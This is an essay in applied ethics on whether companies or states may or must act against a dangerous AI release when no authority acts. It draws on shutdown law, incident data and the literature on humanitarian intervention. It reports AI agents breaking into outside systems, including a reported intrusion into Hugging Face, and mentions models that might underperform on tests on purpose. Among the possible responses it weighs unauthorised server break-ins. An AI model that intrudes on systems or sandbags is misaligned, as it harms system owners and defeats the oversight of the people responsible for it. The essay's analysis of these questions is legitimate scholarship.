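# Whether private actors and states must act against a dangerous AI release when no authorised body does

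## What is missing when a dangerous AI system is released and no authority acts?

When an aircraft or a car turns out to be dangerous, an authority with legal power usually orders it out of service. Artificial intelligence has no such settled arrangement. A developer can release an AI system that others have good reason to think dangerous, and there may be no institution with the power to stop it, or one that has the power may not use it. Other companies and countries may still be able to do something. This raises questions in ethics and political philosophy about whether they may act without authorisation, whether they must, and which of them must. Older, related questions concern the duty to rescue a stranger, the duties of groups, and armed intervention to protect people abroad.

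An authorised body is an institution with recognised legal power to order that an AI system be stopped or restricted. A self-selected group consists of companies, states or others who decide for themselves to respond together, without a mandate from an authorised body. An unsafe deployment is an AI system that someone has released or put into use despite good evidence that it puts people who neither built it nor chose to use it at serious risk. The evidence does not have to amount to proof or be accepted by the developer.

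### Releasing a system, and taking it back

A trained AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs them. The developer can host the model, keeping the file to itself and letting customers send requests to its servers, or release it with open weights, publishing the file so that anyone can copy and run it. Many recent systems are also agents, which plan and carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. The model by itself only produces output. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of the power to halt machines from escalators to AI, points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request. An ordinary program that holds the account's password sends the email.

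A hosted system is therefore fairly easy to withdraw. A developer that hosts its own model can turn it off for everybody by no longer answering requests or by revoking the passwords. Instructions that the model has already issued may still run, however, and the surrounding program may sit on somebody else's server and switch to another company's model. Perez lists six places to halt an agent: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the electricity supply. Different firms usually control them, and a halt at any one can leave something running elsewhere.

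Publishing the weights removes that option. The developer can delete its own copy and a hosting site can take down the page, but copies on other people's machines remain. Courts and agencies already face this difficulty with other digital goods, because the party bound by an order may not hold the copy. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, ordered two companies to delete face-recognition models, it had to rely on the companies' own sworn statements for confirmation. Outsiders cannot readily confirm a deletion, and further training can make a derived model hard to recognise. It is also hard to monitor how the copies are used. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) note in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that people can use and modify open models with little oversight.

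For open weights, "stopping" a system can only mean making it harder to find, harder to run at scale and harder to connect to anything important. This still has some value, because frontier models run on specialised processors, and anyone who does not own enough of them has to rent them from a company that can refuse.

### Four ways for authority to be absent

The phrase "no authority acts" covers four situations, and they do not have the same moral standing.

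In the simplest case, nobody has the power to act. This is roughly the situation in the US federal government. Perez finds no AI-specific American law or order that lets anyone halt a system in operation, and the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI is expressly not intended to authorise compulsory licensing or pre-approval of new models.

In other cases a body has the power to act but something blocks it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster of 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A federal court suspended the order because the department had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court later held that this was not contempt. Some blocks are built into the law. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent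 danger cannot close the plant, since only a court can do that, at the request of the Secretary of Labor.

An authorised body may also consider the matter and refuse to act. For years American courts used COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, while critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. The Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a challenge in 2016 and allowed the scores at sentencing, with cautions. An official entitled to decide may also consider a proposed power to act and refuse to create it. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely, including every derivative under their control.

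An authorised body may also act too slowly, depending on how fast the harm unfolds. In March 2019 aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, which is quick for aircraft, though the American authority acted last. LinkedIn's dispute with a company that was copying its users' profiles took more than five years. Perez judges that courts and agencies do worst against a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can assemble a record.

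These differences matter because they determine what outsiders would be overriding. If nobody has the power to act, outsiders who step in contradict no official decision. If an authorised body has refused to act, they override the judgement of a body entitled to decide. If the body is merely delayed, they seem more like temporary stand-ins, which gives them a reason to stop once it is ready to act. If the body is blocked, the reason for the block matters. A court that suspends an order because the evidence is too coarse has come close to refusing, whereas a missing signature has no bearing on whether the system is dangerous.

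### Who can order a stop today

Perez searched forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, executive measures, international texts, technical standards and company policies, for a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it. Seven have one. The low proportion is less troubling than it sounds, because thirteen of the forty are near-identical American state laws on companion chatbots, and a dozen more are company policies, standards and international texts, where one would hardly expect to find such a requirement. But the seven also provide less power to stop AI than one might assume. California's AI Transparency Act is included because it requires providers to revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI-made content. Only three of the seven provide for stopping an AI system in operation, and only one binding provision covers the underlying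 general-purpose model.

| Place | Who can order a stop | What the order reaches |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The European Commission, for general-purpose models | Availability on the EU market: restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Vietnam | State management agencies, on a serious incident | The system: suspension, recall or reassessment |
| South Korea | The head of any central administrative agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | Emergency shutdown, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse |
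| China | Regulators, where a provider refuses to correct a breach or the circumstances are serious | The service that the provider offers |
| United States (federal) | Nobody, under AI-specific law | Export control and consumer-protection law reach some cases |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models and restrict access to them. It can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said publicly that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The duties for models with systemic risk also apply to models released under an open licence, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48,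 2026).

The steps reported since then have been questions. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission was reading replies from more than thirty companies, and the requests did not in themselves imply a breach. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, about safety incidents. It is hard to tell from outside whether this is proper care or the fourth kind of absence.

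The EU has delayed another part of its AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems. These include the "stop button" and the duty of businesses using such systems to suspend them when they present a risk. Under the amendments described in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will apply only from December 2027, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By comparison, The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) describes a complete power, under which a whole class of system has been unlawful in the EU since 2 December, with named enforcers, a route for complaints and fines of up to 7% of turnover.

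Washington's main instrument is an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the heads of six large technology companies signed with President Trump in September. It contains nothing on halting a system, and it was still voluntary in early December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Laboratory employees and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called this year for a slower pace, but their calls concern development and do not fill this gap. The administration prefers lawsuits to rules. In October its new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair the harm, but legal experts doubt that existing liability law covers an agent acting on its own (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Companies also have no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour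 found in testing, according to NDTV's *When Must AI Firms Report Dangerous Incidents?*, though the FTC can pursue a company that misleads people about safety.

The AI Kill Switch Act would change this by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported its introduction in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in late November and would cover systems that took more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the earnings test would exclude a brand-new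 release and a model that its developer gives away, two of the cases one would most want to cover. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but what they will do about AI is unclear, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) observe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Before the vote, Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, as Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

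China has gone furthest in treating AI as a possible emergency. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and official guidelines describe how providers should prepare for, monitor, respond to and recover from them. But Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, judge that the present rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security, with catastrophe a secondary concern. They also compare the new American state laws. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Neither state gives the officials who receive these reports the power to interrupt the model.

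### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Besides powers on paper, Perez examined what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, he used 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. The questions were whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements by rules fixed in advance and decided some of the hard cases himself. He then removed the incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

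In 972 of the 1,213 cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Private organisations withdrew the system in 76 of the other 241 cases, agencies or governments issued orders in 58, courts issued orders in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. Automatic technical stops, the built-in kill switches most people picture, were the rarest, with 32 cases.

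Perez examined what was missing in the 972 cases that were not stopped. In 340, a way to stop them was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable but did not exist, because legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. The 506 seem to fit the first kind of absence, in which nobody has the power to act. The 340 include refusal, delay and inattention by people who could have acted, and the coding does not distinguish among these.

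The 80% may not hold more widely because it comes from a catalogue of things that went wrong, which may leave out dangers that somebody quietly averted. The two models also chose the same answer on feasibility in only 60% of cases. Corrected for chance, their agreement scores 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce. When Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, he changed five. The split between legal and technical gaps also depends on his decision to code deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. A reader who thinks that nobody can reliably screen such content would reclassify many of these cases as technical gaps.

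The bigger problem, for a dangerous release, is that the headline finding reverses for agents. In the 35 incidents where an autonomous system was not stopped because no means of stopping it existed, authority was missing in five and technology in thirty. Only six of those thirty involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots. Six cases are too few to generalise from, but they are a reason not to assume that a new law would by itself provide the means to stop an agent.

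### When an authority did act: the June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites.

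The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, and it has not published the directive. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models offered comparable capability, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

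The objection that no harm had yet occurred is weak, because a precaution is meant to come before harm. The objection that similar capability was available elsewhere is better, because it bears on whether the stop made anyone safer. Outsiders could not check whether the bypass was narrow, since the government did not disclose its reasons. A repair within three weeks is consistent with the company's description, but it also means that there was a flaw to fix.

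The episode shows that an authority with no law for stopping an AI system can act within hours by using a power meant for something else. That power was a poor fit because it was aimed at foreigners, while the alleged danger lay in the model. It also left no agreed standard of evidence to argue from. Somani and colleagues had noted the year before that there was no clear threshold for when a loss of control over an AI should trigger an emergency response. The directive also worked only because Anthropic hosted its models. If the weights had been public, the same order would have applied to the company but left copies held by others in use.

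### What others could do

Outsiders can respond in several ways without an order from an authorised body, and these responses can be ranked from least to most intrusive.

1. Warn the developer, officials and the public, and publish the evidence.
2. Refuse, each for itself, to host the system, sell it, or supply the computing power and services it needs.
3. Refuse jointly, by agreement with others who could supply the same things.
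4. Interfere with systems that belong to someone else, for example by breaking into a server to disable the agent or delete the weights.
5. Use force against equipment or people.

The first two steps draw only on the actor's own voice, property and choice of customers, but they still carry risks. Publishing evidence of a dangerous capability may show others how to use it, and refusing a customer may break a contract. A joint refusal consists of the same acts as separate refusals, but it has a different effect because the customer cannot go to another cloud company if all of them refuse. Interference involves acting on other people's property, and is usually a crime.

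The second step has precedents in the 34 cut-offs by platforms and cloud providers in Perez's data, though these make up under 3% of his incidents. He cautions that a company's technical ability to shut somebody out does not give it a legal right to do so, which applies well beyond AI.

### The release case

An invented example with fixed numbers, the release case, makes the arguments easier to compare. A developer works in a country where no law lets anyone stop an AI system. It publishes the weights of an agent that people use for ordinary tasks, and the agent sometimes breaks into outside computer systems while doing them. The developer has seen the evidence but keeps the weights available.

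Ten actors could limit the agent: two sites that host models for download, three cloud companies that rent out processors, three rival developers whose models and services the agent calls on, and two foreign states. Each state is an authorised body at most within its own borders, and none of the ten actors has legal authority over the developer.

If nobody acts, there is a 20% chance that the agent will seriously harm 10,000 people. The ten actors could halve that chance by jointly blocking the agent, but they could not reduce it further because copies are already in circulation. The block would also seriously harm 100 people who have come to depend on the agent, such as patients whose treatment it manages. These figures are correct, and all ten actors know them.

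The block lowers the expected number of people seriously harmed by the agent from 2,000 to 1,000 but seriously harms another 100, for a net reduction of 900. However, it prevents the disaster, and so spares 10,000 people, in only one case in ten. In eight cases the disaster would never have happened, and in one it happens despite the block. The 100 are harmed in all ten cases, though they had no part in releasing the agent.

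## May anyone interfere with a release without authorisation?

Outsiders need no authorisation for the milder responses to a dangerous release. They may usually publish a warning or decline to supply a system, unless a contract or the law obliges a company to provide the service. Companies may also defend their own property. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, as Perez recounts, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

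In a few settings, the law lets anyone present stop a machine that belongs to somebody else. Perez gives the example of the red button beside an escalator. This works because the danger is obvious, recognising it takes no expertise, and pressing the button is generally safe, though a needless stop can injure riders. A dangerous AI release rarely has any of these features, because people dispute the danger, judging it takes expertise, and a stop can do serious harm, as it would to the 100 dependent people in the release case.

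The difficult measures are the ones that override someone else's rights. Breaking into a server to delete a model clearly does so. A joint refusal is harder to place, because it can shut a customer out although each company withholds only what is its own. The argument that outsiders may sometimes take such measures has four premises:

1. The releaser imposes a serious risk on people who have not consented to it.
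2. Whoever does that forfeits some protection against proportionate interference.
3. No authority will act in time.
4. An authority's exclusive claim to act lapses when it does not act.

The argument supports a permission, and whether a duty follows is a separate question.

### Risk without consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares the decision to release a frontier AI model that might escape human control with a taxi driver's offer to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks the developer has a stricter obligation to hold back than the driver, because nobody has a reliable probability for the AI catastrophe, far more is at stake, and the driver, unlike the developer, asks his passengers.

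Häggström accepts that some risk is tolerable, since even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global disaster and nobody should stay indoors for that reason. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a great many for one product. He takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known puzzles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI that person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately, because if every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 of them.

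Lack of consent is a poor explanation of what is wrong with such a release. In medicine, a patient can refuse treatment. If everyone whom a large engineering project might affect had the same veto, no large project could go ahead, and a weaker right would no longer be informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He finds none of this at present. But a self-selected group that blocks a release has no such consent either, so if the only objection were the lack of a collective decision, it would apply to both sides. The better objection is that the release imposes excessive risk on outsiders, which requires somebody to decide how much risk is excessive.

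Häggström places the burden of proof on developers and doubts that current safety tests can meet it. Testers cannot cover every situation a model will face, a capable model might deliberately underperform, and testing already exposes the testers to the model. These are good reasons for caution, but an inadequate test does not show that a model is dangerous. Häggström puts the present risk of extinction in double-digit percentages, and grants that others can contest this. He proposes regulation, international agreements and public pressure, but makes no case for private interference.

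Most of these difficulties do not arise in the release case, because the ten actors know the odds and the developer has seen the evidence. A person could reject all of Häggström's beliefs about extinction and still accept the first premise in this case.

### Forfeiture and the lesser evil

Suppose a quarry owner keeps blasting after seeing rocks land on a public road. Passers-by who take away his detonator do him no wrong, even though he means no harm and taking it would ordinarily be theft. He has forfeited his right against this interference by knowingly endangering others. The interference must still be necessary and proportionate, so the passers-by should first ask him to stop if there is time, and they may not burn down his house. Philosophers disagree about how much fault forfeiture requires, but a developer who has seen evidence of the danger and carries on is a fairly easy case.

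Forfeiture affects only the rights of the person responsible, so it justifies stopping a hosted model better than it justifies interfering with open weights. Stopping a hosted model mainly affects the developer's own servers and income. Once copies of open weights are in circulation, interference takes little from the developer and affects the people who run the copies. Some of them may know that the agent breaks into other people's systems and use it anyway, which weakens their claim against interference, but the patients whose treatment it manages have not forfeited any rights.

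Harming innocent people calls for a lesser-evil justification, meaning that the harm prevents a much greater one. Firefighters have this justification when they pull down an undamaged house to stop a fire from reaching the town. They override the owner's right, but the owner still has it, which is why the town usually owes compensation. Dobos (2013), in *Is Unilateral Intervention Always Unethical?*, uses the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which is acting against it, and violating it, which is acting against it without justification. The firefighters infringe the owner's right but do not violate it.

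In the release case, the block spares an expected 1,000 people and harms 100, a ratio of ten to one. Many people would accept that ratio for a town threatened by fire. It is harder to accept here, because there is a 90% chance that the 100 suffer and nobody benefits. The ratio also depends on the odds. If the chance of disaster were 2%, the block would harm as many people as it spared in expectation, and it would stop preventing a *much* greater harm well before the odds fell that low.

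How the group causes the harm also matters. A cloud company that stops renting out processors withdraws its own help. Whether this infringes the patients' rights depends on whether the company promised them the service or encouraged them to rely on it. Someone who breaks into a hospital's server and deletes the agent infringes the hospital's rights regardless of any promise. The break-in needs much more justification, even if the same 100 people suffer in both cases.

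### Locke and Kant on private enforcement

Sometimes it is clear that no authority will act in time, as in the release case, where the developer's country has no law under which anyone could act. But in practice outsiders may be too quick to assume this. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models came only three days after their release. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, under protest, at the American government's request, although Perez finds that the request rested only on voluntary agreements.

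The idea that an authority loses its exclusive right to enforce by failing to act is more contentious. One reason to believe it is that governments owe people protection. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a paper about hypothetical legal rights for AI systems, starts from the premise that people have a right to be protected by their states from catastrophic harm caused by AI. A state that fails to protect civilians may in some cases be responsible under international law. If a state is entitled to be the only enforcer because it protects people, a serious failure to protect them weakens that entitlement. But it does not follow that the entitlement passes to whoever steps in, just as neighbours do not gain custody of a child when a neglectful guardian loses it.

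The English philosopher John Locke offers a way to close this gap in *Excerpts from Second Treatise of Government*. In Locke's state of nature, people live under no common government, but they must still preserve themselves and, when their own survival is not at stake, preserve the rest of mankind as much as they can. A moral law forbidding harm would be useless if nobody could enforce it, so Locke puts its enforcement "into every man's hands", to the degree needed to hinder violations, before any government exists. On this view, outsiders who step in where no government can act need no special authority, because they use a power that everybody has.

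Locke did not think private enforcement worked well. The first defect of the state of nature listed in the chapter reprinted as *Of Property and Government* is the lack of a settled, known law that everyone accepts as the standard of right and wrong. *John Locke* (2010), an introduction to his thought, adds that people do best to entrust the power to punish to a state, which can use it impartially. Locke therefore treats private enforcement as permissible, but its defects are his reason for having a government.

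Immanuel Kant's objection applies even to people who interfere with good intentions and good evidence. *The Postulate of Public Right*, a study of his *Doctrine of Right* (1797), ascribes to him the view that people can stand in rightful relations only under a shared legal order. On this view, each person has a right not to be subject to another's choice, so far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone under a general law. If one person enforces a private judgement against another, the second is subject to the first's choice, even when the judgement is correct. The second person would have an equal claim to enforce the opposite judgement, so only a law made in the name of both can bind them.

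The two views seem strongest in different cases. Dobos compares a neighbour who tries to make someone wear a seatbelt with one who restrains a man about to attack his wife. The first has no right to enforce the traffic code, but the second needs no special authority, at least when there is no time to call the police, because assault is wrong whether or not a law forbids it. Knowingly running a 20% risk of serious harm to 10,000 strangers resembles the assault, while releasing a model slightly above some threshold of computing power resembles the missing seatbelt. Much of the dispute concerns cases in between, where people agree that reckless releases are wrong but disagree about which releases are reckless. Kant's view is stronger in those cases, because a general duty not to endanger others does not settle how much risk is acceptable.

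Kant's concern also applies to companies that take on government's tasks. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes how the heads of the three leading American AI companies published proposals in June and July 2026 that together amounted to a system of regulation, without a treaty or a vote. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing, modelled on aviation safety, with legal power to block releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. These proposals are not binding, and a legislature that adopted Amodei's would create the kind of public authority Kant asks for. But if the companies enforced their own standards by cutting off a competitor, its rivals would be judging it, however sensible the standards were.

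### Rwanda and Kosovo

Political philosophers have examined these questions most closely in the case of armed intervention to protect people from their own government. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another. The two main exceptions are self-defence and force that the Security Council authorises. The legal theorist Fernando Tesón argues that customary international law has added a right of humanitarian intervention. In his 2006 doctoral thesis, *Legitimacy and Humanitarian Intervention*, Pattison replies that too few interveners have claimed such a right for it to have become law.

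In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia to stop attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The UN Security Council had called the situation a threat to peace but had not authorised force, and Russia and China had made clear that they would veto any resolution that did. An independent international commission later called the intervention "legitimate, but not legal". Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, challenged people who thought the missing mandate settled the matter to imagine that a coalition of states had been ready to defend the Tutsi before the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, but that the Council had not approved it promptly. "Should such a coalition have stood aside and allowed the horror to unfold?" he asked. He also challenged those who welcomed Kosovo as the start of an era of military action outside the established procedures.

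Kofi Annan asked whether a coalition ready to stop the Rwandan genocide should have stood aside if the Security Council had not authorised it to act. Some 800,000 people died, and few would answer yes. Recchia (2016), in *Authorising humanitarian intervention*, denies that Rwanda counts against requiring authorisation, because no such coalition existed. He cites the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler's judgement that the Council would readily have given a mandate to any state that asked for one in April or May 1994. No state was willing to go. This does not answer Annan's question of principle, and Recchia accepts that an unbiased, well-informed and capable state should probably be welcome to stop a clear genocide if no proper body would authorise it. He thinks this combination of conditions is so rare that the rule should make no allowance for it.

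### Recchia's five reasons for requiring approval

Recchia concedes that the Security Council is unrepresentative and often deadlocked, but defends requiring approval because of the results this produces. Any standing organisation responsible for security may give the approval, provided that its strongest member cannot simply impose its will. Ideally this is the Security Council, and otherwise a regional body such as NATO or the African Union. A coalition formed for the occasion does not count, because it neither restrains the intervener nor supplies independent information. He quotes a former American official as saying that "Some coalition is always available". By this standard, the ten actors in the release case would be no more authorised together than one acting alone.

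He argues that approval lowers the risk of war between powerful states. Leaders who think their own intentions are good tend to assume that foreigners agree, but a rival may see an invasion. Asking for approval lets rivals object and signals a limited aim. The signal fails if interveners exceed their mandate, as they arguably did in Libya in 2011, when states authorised to protect civilians went on to overthrow the government and angered Russia. Pattison thinks people exaggerate the risk of war, since other states condoned Tanzania's invasion of Uganda in 1979 and, to some extent, the Kosovo campaign. However, a few calm outcomes are weak evidence when war is unlikely in any one case but would do enormous harm.

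Second, approval makes pretexts harder to sustain. A state that seeks a mandate may have to show its intelligence to other governments, and the organisation can send its own investigators. Recchia's examples of pretexts include Russia's claim that it intervened in Georgia in 2008 to protect the South Ossetians. Pattison had argued two years earlier that unauthorised interventions would encourage few such abuses, because states determined to go to war already claim self-defence. Georgia is only partial evidence against him, because Russia found humanitarian language useful but might have invaded without it.

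Recchia's third reason is that governments under pressure to act make honest mistakes, because they settle on a view too early and then read new evidence to fit it. In April 1993 Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, argued that the United States might have to bomb in Bosnia alone, relying on what Recchia calls fragmentary information. President Clinton held out for NATO's agreement. Recchia believes that the need to persuade reluctant allies raised the standard of evidence and secured peacekeepers for after the war. But the air strikes that helped end the war followed the massacre of about 8,000 people at Srebrenica in July 1995. The massacre was part of the better evidence, and earlier action might have prevented it. Recchia also admits that approval did not prevent a hasty judgement about Libya, because so many governments already favoured intervention there that nobody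 demanded much proof.

Recchia's fourth reason for requiring approval is moral hazard, the tendency of insurance to encourage risk-taking. Rebels who expect rescue may fight on, or provoke atrocities to bring it about. In November 1998 the Kosovo Liberation Army stepped up its attacks while Serbia was largely complying with American demands, and the European Union's envoy believed it wanted to provoke retaliation and draw the Americans in. Requiring approval makes rescue less certain, and rebels can no longer obtain it by lobbying a single government. Two studies that Recchia cites found little evidence that hopes of intervention start rebellions. He relies on the weaker claim that such hopes prolong and intensify rebellions.

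Finally, approval makes it easier to find help afterwards. After invading Iraq without UN approval in 2003, the United States and Britain recruited about 16,000 troops from other countries. By May 2007 about 7,000 remained, alongside more than 150,000 Americans. In Haiti and the Balkans, where the interveners had approval from the UN or NATO, other countries shared the burden for longer. The occupation of Iraq was far more violent, so the lack of approval can explain only part of the difference. In Libya the interveners had approval but left no stabilisation force.

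### How much legal status matters

Pattison reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He finds little moral significance in an intervener's legal status. One argument for its significance is that international law rests on the consent of states. But many governments do not represent their people, states often consent under pressure, and new states are bound by treaties they never signed. Another argument is that the Security Council sensibly balances fairness against the need to keep powerful countries inside the system. Pattison agrees that such a balance is needed but denies that the Council achieves it, since the veto sacrifices fairness without restraining the countries that hold it.

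He concludes that an authorised intervener is only "mildly preferable" to an unauthorised one, and that an intervener's chance of success matters far more. Given a choice between a well-meaning state that would save 10,000 people and a self-interested one that would save 10,001, with everything else equal, he would choose the second. Recchia is more doubtful that self-interested wars produce good results. Tanzania removed the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin to protect its own security, and the civil war that followed killed an estimated 500,000 people, compared with 300,000 under Amin.

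Pattison and Recchia disagree less about principle than this suggests. Both give great weight to consequences, but they interpret a short and messy record differently. If Recchia is right, approval matters because it exposes pretexts and errors, and a legal mandate given without scrutiny would be worth much less. Pattison confines his claim to humanitarian intervention and thinks states should probably seek authorisation for other uses of force.

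### How far the parallel reaches AI

Atrocities are usually visible and under way, whereas the harm from a release is often a forecast. This is a difference of degree, since Pattison describes the Kosovo campaign as essentially preventative, and even in Bosnia, where the killing was under way, estimates of the dead ranged from 25,000 to more than 200,000. But observers in Bosnia could count graves and question survivors, whereas people who agree on every test result for a new AI system may still disagree widely about the chance of disaster. The group in the release case knows that the chance is 20%, but no real group would know this. Recchia's concern about honest mistakes therefore applies more strongly to AI than to war.

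His concern about pretexts applies here too, because three of the ten actors compete with the developer and would gain customers from a block. The danger of escalation is smaller, though two foreign states that block another country's product might provoke trade retaliation. Moral hazard could take a new form, in which legislators delay legislation because they expect companies to deal with the worst releases. A block also needs lasting cooperation, as a peacekeeping force does, because one cloud company can undo much of it by resuming service.

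A second difference, which favours intervention, is that most measures against a release are not military. A company can refuse to rent out processors without using force, and can reverse the refusal if the evidence changes. Even Recchia, who rules out all unauthorised humanitarian warfare, leaves concerned countries free to send aid, take in refugees and mediate. The equivalents for AI are warnings, help for people at risk and refusals by individual companies. His argument applies most strongly to break-ins and physical attacks. It also applies to some extent to joint refusals, which can be as decisive as a legal ban without the scrutiny a ban requires.

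### When an authority has refused

Dobos denies that a refusal must bind outsiders more than silence does. He holds that a state must ask the Security Council for a mandate if there is time and some prospect of success, but may go ahead if the Council says no. By signing the Charter, states promised one another not to act alone. A promise may be broken for a sufficiently urgent need, as when someone misses an appointment to help the victim of an accident. A state that never asked cannot claim that it needed to break its promise, because it might have been able to keep it without leaving the victims worse off. He admits that it looks curious to require states to ask but not to obey, but he would hold this view even if the UN were perfectly just and effective.

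Dobos's conclusion assumes that every other condition for intervening is clearly met, but a refusal to authorise is often a reason to doubt that. Dobos himself says that a state unable to convince others may lack the confidence that going to war requires, though he adds that the veto weakens this inference because one country can block what nearly all the others accept. How much a refusal should count as evidence therefore depends on how the authority reached it. If a regulator has tested an AI system, heard both sides and found the danger tolerable, outsiders should reconsider their own estimate. If it declined to act in order to protect a trade negotiation, outsiders have learned nothing about the system. They can usually learn little from a regulator's silence, unless it has had the evidence for a long time.

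A refusal can also carry democratic weight. When an elected government decides after open debate to tolerate a risk, it sets the level of danger its citizens will live with, and outsiders who override it take that decision away from them. This is a strong reason not to interfere when the danger stays within the country. It is much weaker for open weights, because anyone can copy them across a border and most of the people at risk had no vote. It does not apply in the release case, because the developer's country has made no law on the matter.

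A government that declines to ban a system has not ordered anyone to supply it, so a cloud company may still turn the customer away. Breaking into computers is different, because criminal law usually forbids it already. In the United States, the executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access or damage computers without authorisation. Anyone there who used an AI tool to break into a server and delete a dangerous agent could not claim that the authorities had been silent, because the break-in is prohibited even if they have said nothing about the release.

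## Does being able to prevent the harm create a duty to act?

A person can be allowed to do something without having a duty to do it. Someone is allowed to run into a burning house to save a stranger, for example, but few people would blame a passer-by who waited for the fire brigade. Likewise, the ten actors in the release case might be allowed to block the agent but have no duty to do so.

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, gives the best-known argument against such a freedom. Anyone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial beside a death. Singer bases this on a principle with a strong and a moderate form. The strong form holds that people who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. The moderate form requires them to act only if they can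 prevent something *very* bad without sacrificing anything morally significant. If a pianist could save a stranger's life only by losing a finger, the strong form would require it, because a finger is not comparable to a life, but the moderate form would not, because losing a finger is morally significant. Singer accepts the strong form, but argues that even the moderate one would transform the way affluent people live.

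Neither form of Singer's principle requires people to do whatever produces the best overall outcome. Singer allows that the duty can lapse if preventing the harm would mean doing something wrong in itself, so the principle does not automatically require anyone to break into a server to prevent a larger harm. It applies most easily to actions that involve little sacrifice and hurt nobody, such as passing on evidence of a danger.

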